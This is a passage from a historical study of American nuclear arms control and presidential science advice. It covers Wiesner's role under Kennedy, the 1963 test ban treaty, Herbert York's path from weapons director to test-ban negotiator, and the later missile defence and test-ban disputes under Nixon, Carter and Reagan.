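The last two figures come from the tables in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. Wiesner remembered 200 as Eisenhower's limit, but the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* gives the goal as 540. If 540 is right, Wiesner was asking a president who had promised more missiles to build fewer than Eisenhower had planned.

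In November 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Wiesner and several White House aides reviewed McNamara's budget. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that most of them thought the planned forces larger than military needs alone could justify. They asked, for example, whether the country needed 41 Polaris submarines to threaten 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already ordered would threaten about 150.

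Wiesner recalled that when they argued in front of Kennedy, McNamara said he could not ask Congress for fewer than 1,000 missiles after all the talk of a missile gap. Kennedy accepted this. McNamara also had military reasons. He told Kennedy that year that a small force aimed only at cities would not protect America's allies, and that missiles aimed at Soviet bases could limit the damage in a war.

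Two years later the government's own figures supported Wiesner's view that extra missiles added little. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* estimated that an American attack without Minutemen would kill 115 million Soviet citizens. With 1,000 Minutemen the total would be 160 million, and with 1,200 it would be 164 million. McNamara was then planning for 1,200. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, Kaysen thought 950 could do almost the same job but did not press for a cut. The United States eventually stopped at 1,000.

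### Missile defence and other savings

Wiesner had more success against weapons with technical faults. Early in the administration he gave Kennedy a list of bad projects that survived because they had political support. It included the nuclear-powered aircraft, which Kennedy cancelled, and the B-70 bomber, which he cut back.

Nike Zeus was a harder case because McNamara wanted it. The Army's system would fire nuclear-armed rockets at incoming warheads, and in 1961 McNamara proposed to protect six cities with it for about $3.6 billion. Taylor's memorandum sets out the objections. Nike Zeus would work against warheads without decoys, but it would be marginal against a few simple decoys and useless against better ones. The Soviet Union could develop decoys while the Army installed the system. Once six cities had a defence, others would demand one, and a 29-city version would cost about $15 billion.

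Wiesner agreed with these objections, but instead of making the case to Kennedy himself, he asked Jack Ruina, who had led a critical Pentagon study of missile defence, to brief the president. Wiesner said he did not need to add anything after the briefing. Kennedy never deployed Nike Zeus. An outside critic could have made the same argument about decoys, but Wiesner's position let him choose who presented it to the president.

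### Back to testing

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests. Ogle counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days. Kennedy and Macmillan immediately proposed a ban on atmospheric tests. On 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground.

The Joint Chiefs had wanted to resume testing since the start of the administration. That summer Brown, who had moved from Livermore to run research at the Pentagon, wrote that underground tests should begin again as soon as it was politically expedient. Kennedy had waited, which left the United States unable to match the Soviet atmospheric series quickly, because it had dismantled most of its test facilities after 1958.

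In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, written that autumn, Wiesner told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that there was no critical need for atmospheric tests. He relied on a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, which had found that designers could do most of their work underground, though some of it would be harder and more expensive. Of the five kinds of weapons development the Pentagon had listed, Wiesner thought only trials of complete missile and anti-missile systems had to take place in the atmosphere, and most of those would not be ready for some time.

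In November Glenn Seaborg, by then chairman of the AEC, sent Kennedy a proposal for 27 atmospheric tests, according to Foreign Relations of the United States. A White House paper from early 1962, published by the Office of the Historian, ranks proof tests of existing warheads as the least important and says many technical advisers thought them unnecessary. Tests to make warheads lighter mattered more, because a missile with a lighter warhead could also carry decoys. The most important tests would show the effects of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, where they might blind the radars of a missile defence. The paper says no single test justified resuming atmospheric tests. It argues mainly that the United States could not safely refrain from testing while the Soviet Union remained free to surprise it again.

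The paper also argues against the obvious compromise of preparing for tests but holding them only if the Soviets tested again. William Penney, who had led Britain's bomb programme, had told Kennedy that first-rate scientists in an open society would not keep their minds on problems they could study only if another country broke an agreement. This was a good objection to an informal pause, but it applied equally to a treaty unless inspectors could detect Soviet preparations.

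The advisers who favored restraint disagreed with one another. Hans Bethe led the panel that studied the Soviet tests and found substantial progress. He supported proof tests of American warheads and no longer considered a test ban the most promising first step towards disarmament.

At the National Security Council meeting on 27 February 1962, nearly everyone favoured atmospheric tests. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, spoke of their moral and political drawbacks but would not say outright that he opposed them. McNamara and Brown said they would give up the tests in return for a treaty with inspection, while General Lyman Lemnitzer said the Joint Chiefs could not approve such a treaty. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the 497th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) records only one opinion on policy from Wiesner, that disarmament became more difficult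 with each passing year.

The surviving written advice from that winter was that the tests would be militarily useful and that the country would be safe without them. That is milder than the "strong position" against testing that Wiesner remembered in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, though he may have been blunter in private. Kennedy announced on 2 March that he would prepare for tests, and the series ran in the Pacific from 25 April to 3 November. Wiesner thought the decision was more political than technical, but he did not dispute Kennedy's judgement that refusing to test would have done him great political damage at home.

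### The argument over inspections

In January 1962 Kaysen's *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* had proposed a smaller agreement that banned only atmospheric tests, which anyone could detect without sending inspectors. He expected the ban to pause the most visible part of the arms race for three or four years. He argued that if the Soviets prepared in secret and then broke the treaty, they would need about five years to get from a revealing test to a large missile defence, which would give the United States time to respond. He added that the United States was far ahead in underground testing, so the Soviets would probably lose more time than the Americans.

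Kennedy and Macmillan offered a limited test ban treaty in August 1962 as an alternative to a full ban. Khrushchev rejected it and still wanted a full ban with little or no inspection. In October the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and in their last letters of the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote of returning to arms control. Wiesner thought the crisis made the risks of a treaty look small compared with the risk of war.

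The remaining dispute was over how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. American officials first wanted about 20 visits, enough to check a fifth of the doubtful signals. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), Burr and Montford report that the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that secrecy kept the error hidden for several years. Fewer earthquakes meant fewer signals to check, and by the end of 1962 the Americans thought 8 to 10 visits would deter cheating.

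On 19 December Khrushchev accepted what he believed was an American offer of two to four. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, insisted that he had said eight to ten in an informal conversation without an interpreter, and his aide confirmed the figures. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

Wiesner later said that the exact number of inspections hardly mattered. Most of the American advisers did not expect to carry out even one, and wanted the right to inspect mainly so that opponents at home could not claim the Soviets were testing undetected. Yet Wiesner had made a full ban harder to get by helping keep the demand for inspections alive. When American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash agreed in September 1962 that automatic seismic stations could monitor a ban, he gave Kennedy his honest technical judgment that the stations could not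 replace inspections, because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

### The Moscow treaty

Kennedy also wanted a ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China. In June 1963 he gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington. Khrushchev praised it, and the governments agreed to meet in Moscow. Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to seek a full ban and to settle for less if necessary. The talks opened on 15 July, and Khrushchev said at once that he would no longer accept any inspections.

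The delegations turned to the Western draft of August 1962, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that the Soviets objected to a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in those places and another allowing a country to withdraw. On 17 July the Americans gave up the first clause to keep the second. The delegations initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

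### The Senate hearings

The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs could probably have defeated it. In April they had argued that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing vigorously in all environments. They supported the treaty in August on conditions that became known as the four safeguards. The government would:

- run a large and continuing programme of underground tests;
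- maintain modern weapons laboratories that could keep good scientists;
- stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
- improve its ability to detect foreign tests.

Even then the support was grudging. *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*, in Papers Past, reports that General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, said he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it, and that the head of the Strategic Air Command opposed it despite the signing.

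The Foreign Relations Committee held its hearings from 12 to 27 August. McNamara testified that the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and was "manifestly superior" to the Soviet Union, according to Real Time 1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. He argued that the treaty would help preserve that lead. Seaborg, Brown, Herbert York and Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos also supported ratification. The Federation of American Scientists named Lewis Strauss, Edward Teller and John Foster, then running Livermore, as the main opposing witnesses.

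Teller's central argument concerned missile defence. According to Past Daily's *Dr. Edward Teller*, he told a television audience on 1 September that the Soviet Union had learned from its atmospheric tests and was developing anti-missile systems, and that the United States was falling behind. He argued that only explosions high in the atmosphere could show how a defence would behave in a nuclear war. In his view, the treaty would leave both arsenals in place and stop the United States from learning how to protect itself. His older argument about hidden underground tests did not apply, since this treaty allowed underground testing.

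This was a serious argument, and the White House had stressed it in early 1962, when it called high-altitude tests the most important in its own series. The United States had since held that series, so the administration could reasonably say it knew more. The better reply, taken from the case against Nike Zeus, was that decoys would defeat the system whether or not its radars worked through a nuclear explosion, and more tests would not change that. Teller himself admitted that a missile defence would be unreliable at best.

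Few senators sided with Teller. He testified in private to Senator John Stennis's subcommittee, but Vaccaro (1963) later reported, on 18 August, that the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee expected fewer than 20 votes against the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 16 to 1. Stennis's subcommittee warned of "serious—perhaps even formidable" military disadvantages. In the floor debate, recorded in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), one senator claimed that every witness but Teller thought the advantages outweighed the risks. The claim overlooked Foster and Strauss, but it shows how isolated Teller had become. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

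### Who gained from the treaty

The treaty achieved its main public purpose of ending atmospheric testing by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford cite a government study completed in 2001 that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests, but on a much smaller scale than the superpowers had.

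The treaty did not slow American weapons development. The United States had held about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958, and a record 96 in 1962. From 1964 to 1970 it held about 45 a year, all underground. The Defense Department and the AEC began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, during the Senate hearings. Wiesner conceded that underground testing, which everyone had expected to be a costly inconvenience, worked better than the old methods.

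The safeguards also gave the laboratories a political commitment to their budgets that did not depend on weapons orders. Livermore had grown during the moratorium without such a commitment, but the government was about to spend much less on new missiles because it had already ordered most of those it wanted. The government's budget for strategic offensive forces was due to fall from $9.1 billion in the 1962 budget year to $5.3 billion in 1965. Kaysen estimated in January 1962 that readiness for atmospheric tests alone would cost $30 million to set up and $15 million a year to maintain.

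The treaty's result was close to the fallout limit that Teller and Libby had proposed in 1958 to protect testing from public pressure. Teller and Foster still opposed the treaty, which suggests they cared about missile defence itself and were not only protecting Livermore's business.

The advisers who favored restraint won on public health, and the laboratories benefited from the treaty's terms. It is uncertain whether the advisers could have won more. Wiesner recalled that Kennedy toured the country after the treaty, found far more enthusiasm than he had expected, and came back thinking he should have fought harder for a full ban. The Senate might have been persuadable, but Khrushchev was a separate obstacle. He wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

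## Herbert York from weapons director to arms control negotiator, 1958–2009

Herbert York directed Livermore until March 1958, then spent three years judging new weapons in Washington. He testified for the 1963 test ban treaty, and by 1964 he was arguing in print that more weapons research would not make the United States safer. President Carter chose him in 1979 to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, but York left the post in 1981 without a treaty.

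### Judging weapons at the Pentagon

York went to Washington as chief scientist of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Eisenhower administration set up after Sputnik. According to *Remembering Herb York* (Olson, 2021), he directed its research on space and missile defence. He also sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. *304. Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists him as a member of the Bethe panel on nuclear testing, for both Livermore and ARPA. Later in 1958 Eisenhower made him the first director of defense research and engineering, the Pentagon's top research post.

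At Livermore, York had looked for customers for his laboratory's bombs, but now he had to compare the projects that the Army, Navy and Air Force brought to him. The services were developing six large missiles: Atlas, Titan, Minuteman, Polaris, and the shorter-range Thor and Jupiter. York believed that three would be enough, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York* recounts. Thor and Jupiter, for example, did much the same job for rival services, but all six missiles went into service.

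York had more support in opposing two new bombers that the Air Force wanted. The B-70 would fly at three times the speed of sound, and a nuclear-powered bomber could stay in the air for very long periods. York thought the existing B-52 was good enough. When Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft in March 1961, he told Congress that it had taken nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, with little prospect of a useful aircraft. Kennedy kept a few B-70 prototypes but expected even those to cost $1.3 billion in all. PSAC and Wiesner had also opposed these projects, so York can take only part of the credit.

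In *Interview with Herbert F. York* (2007), York said that he, Eisenhower and others had tried to control "overkill", meaning far more weapons than there were targets worth destroying, but had not done a very good job.

York did not oppose military technology, however. Once, while the secretary of defense and his deputy were both away, he had to settle a dispute over a reconnaissance satellite. The Air Force wanted to launch it slightly eastward from California to gain a little speed from the earth's rotation. The Navy officer in charge of the range refused because the rocket would pass over a county park. York reasoned that most of the German V-2 rockets fired at London had killed nobody and that the workers' drive to the launch site was more dangerous than the flight, so he ordered the launch. In January 1961 he also filled in as secretary until McNamara took office, with a line from his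 bedroom to the war room.

### Why his views changed

As a student at Berkeley, York heard Oppenheimer lecture on the arms race. But Lawrence told him to concentrate on his work, and he did, as he recalled in *Lecture by Herbert F. York* (2007). Arms Control Wonk reports that York's view of nuclear weapons changed after he left Livermore, and that he credited Eisenhower and his PSAC colleagues with part of the change.

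In *Reflections on a Career in Physics* (2003), York recalled that President Eisenhower thought only nuclear weapons and superior technology could answer the Soviet threat in the short run, but that the weapons were also a danger in the long run. Eisenhower therefore had to build them while looking for a way to limit them. York had already encountered this attitude at Livermore, when Eisenhower turned down some of the weapons York proposed.

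York moved toward arms control gradually. Arms Control Wonk credits him with advising Eisenhower to accept Khrushchev's offer of a test moratorium in March 1958. But York remembered holding back when PSAC's other members agreed that a test ban would serve the national interest, because he thought scientists should not settle such a question. The others told him, "You're all we've got." York was speaking 45 years later and may have confused some details, but he had little reason to invent a story that made him look slower than his colleagues.

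York was also reacting against Edward Teller. York said that when they started Livermore, they all believed great breakthroughs in bomb design were waiting to be discovered. Twenty years later he no longer believed it. He dismissed Teller's "third generation" weapons, which would turn a nuclear explosion into a directed beam, as salesmanship.

In his farewell address of January 1961, Eisenhower warned against the military-industrial complex and a "scientific-technological elite", and some of his science advisers took the second phrase as an insult. York asked him in the 1960s whom he had meant. "Teller and von Braun," Eisenhower replied, referring to the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. He said both men kept bringing him inventions and warning that the country was doomed without them. York's recollection is the only evidence for this exchange, but it is consistent with Eisenhower's irritation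 in 1957 at scientists who made public policy.

### More power, less security

In October 1964 Wiesner and York published *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* in *Scientific American*, and the CIA kept a copy. They wrote that American military power had risen steadily since the war while national security had fallen. A Soviet attack could have killed millions of Americans in the early 1950s, tens of millions by the late 1950s, and about 100 million by 1964. The Soviet Union was in an even worse position. Their "considered professional judgment" was that the dilemma had "no technical solution".

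They based this conclusion mainly on the difficulty of defence. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, the defenders won by shooting down about one bomber in ten on each raid, because a bomber could not do enough damage in the ten trips it could expect to make. A nuclear attacker might have ten missiles for every important target, so even if the defence stopped 90% of them, an average of one warhead would still reach each target. The defence had succeeded in 1940 with each bomber making about ten deliveries, but against missiles it had to keep the average below a tenth of a delivery each, which made the task about a hundred times harder.

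Defences also tended to arrive too late. In the early 1950s the United States began SAGE, a network of radars and computers to direct fighters and missiles against Soviet bombers. By the time SAGE was due to be ready, the Soviet Union had missiles that could destroy SAGE's few unprotected control centres and clear the way for the bombers. Nike Zeus, besides its trouble with decoys, would not have covered most of the cities it was meant to protect until the end of the 1960s. Wiesner and York still wanted research on missile defence to continue, partly because it was the best way to invent devices that would defeat such a defence.

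Their case against further testing was more mathematical. Almost any nuclear warhead that reaches a city will destroy it, so an attack's success depends on whether the missiles work. If each missile has a probability *r* of working, the chance that at least one of *N* missiles succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. With *r* at 0.7, one missile has a 70% chance, two have 91% and three about 97%. A bigger bomb on a single missile leaves the chance at 70%. A bigger bomb does help against a concrete missile silo, but the benefit grows only with the cube root of its yield, and better accuracy or more missiles would help more. Tests could improve a warhead's yield for its weight, which offered the least return of these improvements.

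Advocates of testing also wanted better data on the effects of nuclear explosions. Wiesner and York answered that military planners faced much larger uncertainties, such as how many missiles the enemy would have and where it would aim them. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the other uncertainties together amount to 10 units and the uncertainty about weapons effects to 1, the total is √101, or about 10.05. Perfect knowledge of weapons effects would reduce the total only to 10.

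The article appeared a month before the presidential election, when Barry Goldwater was accusing President Johnson's administration of neglecting new weapons. Wiesner was campaigning for Johnson, but the article's calculations do not depend on his politics. He and York had access to secret information and assured readers that none of it would weaken their conclusions.

York developed the argument in *Race to Oblivion* (1970), a book that grew out of a speech he gave when Harold Brown, a former Livermore colleague, became president of the California Institute of Technology. As York walked out in the procession, a woman told him that the speech had been written in Moscow. The book describes what he called the fallacy of the last move, in which politicians assume that the other side will not respond to a new weapon. According to Magraw (2009), in *Herbert York (1921-2009)*, York thought many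 weapons advocates drew much of their self-esteem from what they considered a holy cause. He did not think money or strategy explained the opposition to arms control.

*Race to Oblivion* also claims that the technology of the arms race had a life of its own, almost independent of politics, and that America's unilateral decisions had set the pace for most steps in the race. These claims are hard to reconcile. If the second is right, American leaders could have slowed the race by deciding differently, and York's own experience with the B-70 and the nuclear-powered bomber supports that view.

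### The case for modernisation

Wiesner and York measured security by how many people an attack could kill, but it also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 100,000 lives a year. If new weapons raise the toll to 100 million but cut the chance to 0.05%, the expected loss falls to 50,000. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but defenders of modernisation can plausibly say that an attack became less likely. With light warheads and solid fuel, missiles in submarines and silos could survive a surprise attack and so deter one. Wiesner and York themselves recommended these partial technical solutions in their 1964 article.

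UC San Diego's *"Making Weapons, Talking Peace" new book by Herbert York* (1987) quotes York as conceding that leaders' fear of nuclear war had "a stabilizing effect". He noted that European countries had not fought one another for more than 40 years. In 2004 he said that forgoing the hydrogen bomb would have made the arms race worse. He thought Americans would have reacted frantically if the Soviet Union had developed the bomb first.

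Deterrence justifies a force that can survive an attack, but not every new weapon. Arms Control Wonk quotes York's judgement that improvements in accuracy had affected the arms race more than any technology except the hydrogen bomb. An accurate missile can destroy an enemy missile in its silo, which gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. Modernisation therefore made war less likely in some ways and more likely in others. York was right that modernisation could not protect the population, but he and Wiesner overstated their case when they treated every increase in destructive power as a loss of security.

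### The test ban talks, 1979–1981

In *The Great Test-Ban Debate*, published in Scientific American in 1972, York argued that the time might be ripe for a ban on all tests. In 1977 Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, asked his opinion. Norris Bradbury, the former director of Los Alamos, and the physicist Richard Garwin had written that the country could maintain its weapons without testing. York replied that they were technically right but that a ban would not last. He expected the national security establishment to worry about what it could no longer check and eventually demand new tests.

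The White House appointed him chief negotiator anyway. In *Interview with Herbert Frank York, July 18, 2004* (2007), York recalled that his letter had dismayed officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who feared he would not take the job seriously. He thought a test ban was a good idea and worth trying for, but when he thought about it soberly, he never believed he could get one. Before he took over, he had looked into a quota of perhaps three tests a year. Nobody supported it, because the laboratories found it as much of a nuisance as a ban and the ban's advocates thought it was weak.

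American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating since July 1977. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1979), a British telegram to governors of overseas territories, described an initial three-year ban with a separate agreement on verification, and said the talks might finish in mid-1979. But the American laboratory directors had already lobbied Carter against a full ban, and the negotiators could not agree on the seismic stations. The Soviet Union had agreed to host ten, while Britain had agreed to host only one. The State Department's *229. Editorial Note* quotes Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's warning to the British foreign secretary that the stalemate "could go on indefinitely".

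Margaret Thatcher's new government then took time to study the question. York's delegation reported very little serious negotiation in the round of June and July 1979 (State Department, *237. Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*). That autumn the Soviet delegation gave some ground on inspections by dropping a clause that would have left important details to be settled case by case. York still called the year "less than satisfactory" (State Department, *241. Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*). In March 1980 officials in Washington were still discussing whether to pay for three British stations in the southern hemisphere (State Department, *246. Editorial Note*).

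By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Carter had withdrawn another arms treaty, SALT II, from the Senate (Arms Control Association's *President Carter’s Admirable Arms Control Legacy*). York's delegation expected no important Soviet proposals until relations improved (State Department's *247. Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*). That autumn the United States accused the Soviet Union of conducting tests larger than an earlier agreement allowed. Carter lost the November election, and York left the post in 1981.

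York later said of the treaty that the world situation "just wouldn't support it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Herbert York dies at 87; scientist and arms-control leader*. But the treaty might have failed even in a calmer world, because it had little support in Washington. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, opposed it, and York found few backers in the Senate. Kincade writes in *Banning nuclear tests* that American opponents shifted their argument from whether inspectors could catch cheating to whether untested weapons would remain reliable. York could negotiate with Moscow about inspection, but no Soviet concession could have resolved the concern about reliability.

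### What his weapons work gained him

York's views were already changing while he held his most powerful job, so 1961 is only a rough dividing line.

| Measure | 1952–1961 | After 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to decision-makers | Eisenhower, PSAC, the heads of the armed services | Johnson's PSAC, Brown, Carter's White House |
| Office held | Director of Livermore, then the Pentagon's research chief | Ambassador to the test ban talks |
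| Resources controlled | A weapons laboratory, then authority over military research | A delegation, later a university institute |
| Decisions changed | Polaris warhead; some part in stopping two bombers | No treaty; effect of his writing hard to trace |

York kept much of his access but never regained comparable power over budgets. The institute on conflict and cooperation that he later ran also owed its existence indirectly to the weapons laboratories. Olson recounts that in 1983 California's governor and the president of the University of California decided that the university should do more to prevent the use of nuclear weapons because it managed both laboratories. York continued to advise the laboratories. He died in May 2009.

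York's weapons work made his advice more credible to some people. The Department of Energy's *Herbert F. York, 2000*, written for an award, says that few people so deeply involved in nuclear science could also work with anti-nuclear activists, and that York was heard as an objective expert. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown asked for his opinion, and President Carter sent him to Geneva. But Brown already knew York from Livermore, so friendship may have counted as much as credentials. York's weapons work also made some advocates of a test ban doubt his commitment, and it did not win over the ban's opponents.

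York could hardly have reached these posts if he had held his later views in 1952. Lawrence chose him to plan Livermore, and York recalled Lawrence saying that Oppenheimer was so influential that he had to be removed. A young physicist who thought new weapons made the country less safe would have been an odd choice to plan a laboratory meant to develop them. Without Livermore, York would probably not have joined PSAC or run the Pentagon's research at 37. He might still have worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, as Bethe and Fermi did despite their objections, but they already had reputations that did not depend on Lawrence.

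## Missile defence and the comprehensive test ban since 1964

In 1969 Herbert York and several other former White House advisers testified to Congress against President Nixon's missile defence plan. Less than four years later Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee. The weapons laboratories kept their access to presidents. In 1978 their directors lobbied Carter against a ban on all nuclear tests, and in the 1980s Edward Teller promoted a new kind of weapon to Ronald Reagan's officials.

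### Nixon dismisses his advisers

Nixon's Safeguard system, like Nike Zeus before it, would use nuclear-armed rockets, but mainly to protect American missile silos rather than cities. Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation during Nixon's second term, recalls that Nixon let it be known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgement, rather than on PSAC or Lee DuBridge, his own science adviser. Former PSAC members and science advisers then testified against Safeguard one after another. They raised the old problem of decoys, and added that an attacker could blind the system by destroying a few large radars. One senator said he was "unable to find a former presidential Science Advisor" who wanted to deploy it. That August the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme.

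The second quarrel was over a civilian project, a supersonic airliner. Richard Garwin, a physicist on PSAC, led a White House review panel that advised the government to stop funding it. The administration kept the panel's review confidential, and Garwin testified against the aircraft as a private citizen. Congress ended the funding in 1971.

Nixon had some reason to complain, since a president can't speak freely to advisers who may campaign against him the following month. But according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists in politics, PSAC's main function was to give the president and the Budget Bureau independent advice that could counterbalance the agencies' "sometimes self-serving recommendations". Once Nixon had chosen to rely on the Defense Department, the members could do this only by talking to Congress.

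PSAC's members learned that they had been dismissed in the autumn of 1972, at a meeting about improving their relations with the president. "We've been fired," Luis Alvarez told Stever on his way out. Alvarez had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and testified for the AEC at the Oppenheimer hearing, so Nixon evidently did not distinguish between members by their views on weapons. On 26 January 1973 the White House announced that it would also close its Office of Science and Technology and eliminate the post of science adviser. Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* reported that Stever would take over some of the duties and that the change would take effect on 1 July unless Congress vetoed it. Congress let the change through with little comment.

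Stever accepts that the public dissent was an immediate reason, but thinks that explanation is too simple on its own. Under Eisenhower, PSAC and the science adviser had been almost the only people in the White House working on national security. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, then built up a large staff that took over much of that work. The science office moved on to food, energy and the environment, where its members had less experience and the answers were less clear. The Vietnam War worsened relations further, and Lyndon Johnson had begun to lose confidence in the scientists before Nixon took office.

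The timing supports Stever. The fight over Safeguard was more than three years old when Nixon abolished PSAC, and the same reorganisation abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and a council on space policy. But the committee's decline does not explain the White House's hostility to it. When Stever told two senior officials in January that the government still needed something like PSAC, they said it would not happen, and he found that the White House detested even the name. Nixon probably found PSAC easy to abolish because he no longer used it, and wanted to abolish it because its members had publicly opposed him.

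Garwin later lost another advisory post, as chair of the board that advised the State Department on technical questions of arms control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* reports his account that George W. Bush's administration dismissed the entire board. New administrations often replace advisory panels, so the dismissal is weaker evidence of a grudge than Nixon's refusal of any substitute.

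### The laboratory directors and Carter

When Carter took up the test ban in 1977, the White House again had a science adviser, Frank Press, but no committee like PSAC. Carter wanted an indefinite ban. By November he had persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to give up an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and in January 1978 India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, said that India would renounce such explosions if the ban covered every country.

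The main opposition to a test ban was in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Energy Department and the weapons laboratories argued that without tests nobody could be sure ageing warheads still worked. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, asked Carter why the laboratories had not routinely tested stockpiled weapons if such tests were so critical. He added that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. The Federation of American Scientists supported a ban and disputed the laboratory leaders' belief that their laboratories had to stay open indefinitely.

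Carter gave ground in stages. Leonard (2017), in a student thesis drawn largely from Carter's papers, traces the retreat.

| Date | Carter's position | Who had pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A ban of indefinite length | |
| 20 May 1978 | Five years | State Department, to win over the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department |
| By 11 July 1978 | Three years | Joint Chiefs and Energy Department |
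| September 1978 | Three years, but only after the SALT II treaty | Carter's political advisers, Defense and Energy Departments |

Around the middle of that year, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger arranged for Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore to see President Carter. Agnew later recalled that they talked to Carter for almost two hours, and he had no doubt that they had changed his mind. He said they had influenced Carter "with facts", so that Carter did not introduce the ban.

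Agnew claimed too much, because Carter never adopted the directors' position. Carter refused throughout to allow tests of a kiloton or more during the ban, and in September he told his negotiators to continue. The five-year limit came from the State Department. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, notes that the directors, Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs all complained that nobody had consulted them about it. Carter's political advisers favoured delay because they feared that a Senate fight over testing would sink SALT II, which limited missiles and bombers and mattered more to Carter. Leonard explains the whole retreat without mentioning the directors' visit, and Kincade, writing at the time, blamed doubts about ratification as well as lobbying.

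The directors probably had more effect through the officials who quoted them. At a White House meeting on 2 May, General David Jones of the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban partly because the directors had said they could not maintain adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. He had to admit that they had been talking about an indefinite ban (the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*). After the State Department shortened the ban to meet that objection, the objectors asked for more. On 12 June Schlesinger argued that if Carter would not allow kiloton tests, the real question was whether the ban lasted three years or five (the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*). His deputy Donald Kerr, who became director of Los Alamos the next year, accepted three years in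 July, then told Congress in August that his department also wanted testing to resume automatically afterwards.

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense and a former director of Livermore, said at the May meeting that a firm plan to resume testing would make it easier to keep laboratory staff and would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to extend the ban. His concern about staff was reasonable, because designers with nothing to test might well have left. But his proposal would have made the ban a pause in which the laboratories prepared for more tests.

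The delay was damaging because the talks had been going well. On 2 September Vance and Paul Warnke, the chief negotiator, told Carter they might settle the remaining issues that month. York took over the following year, by which time the talks had stalled. Some weapons scientists disagreed with their directors. In 1983 a physicist with 26 years at Livermore wrote in Physics Today that a full ban was feasible and vital, and that the laboratories bore a heavy responsibility for the arms race.

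### Teller and Reagan

Teller had known Reagan since 1967, when he showed the new governor of California round Livermore. He recommended George Keyworth, a physicist from Los Alamos, who became Reagan's science adviser in 1981. In September 1982 Teller went to the Oval Office and asked for more support for the X-ray laser weapon. On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", later named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Teller was one of his guests at the White House that evening.

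Reagan had wanted a missile defence for years, so Teller did not have to sell him the idea. In 1979 Reagan visited the command centre in Colorado that watched for missile attacks and learned that the country could not stop even one missile. Martin Anderson, an aide who went with him, later described how much this troubled Reagan. Reagan disliked relying on a threat to kill millions of people, and he hoped to get rid of nuclear weapons. He discussed doing so with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, but rejected the deal because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory.

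Reagan also heard from the Joint Chiefs, who told him in February 1983 that missile defence deserved more attention. Teller may have influenced this advice indirectly, because he had talked in January with Admiral James Watkins, the navy's chief and the strongest supporter of missile defence among the Joint Chiefs. But the programme was not the one Teller wanted. Reagan's speech did not mention the X-ray laser, which needed a nuclear explosion to work, and SDI's managers put most of their money into non-nuclear weapons.

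Teller probably strengthened Reagan's belief that scientists could build a defence if he asked them to. No independent committee tested that belief before the speech, and even Keyworth learned of the plan only days in advance. A body like PSAC would very likely have objected, as its former members had objected to Safeguard. Reagan might have gone ahead anyway, since Nixon had proceeded with Safeguard despite their objections.

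### Roy Woodruff's unsent letters

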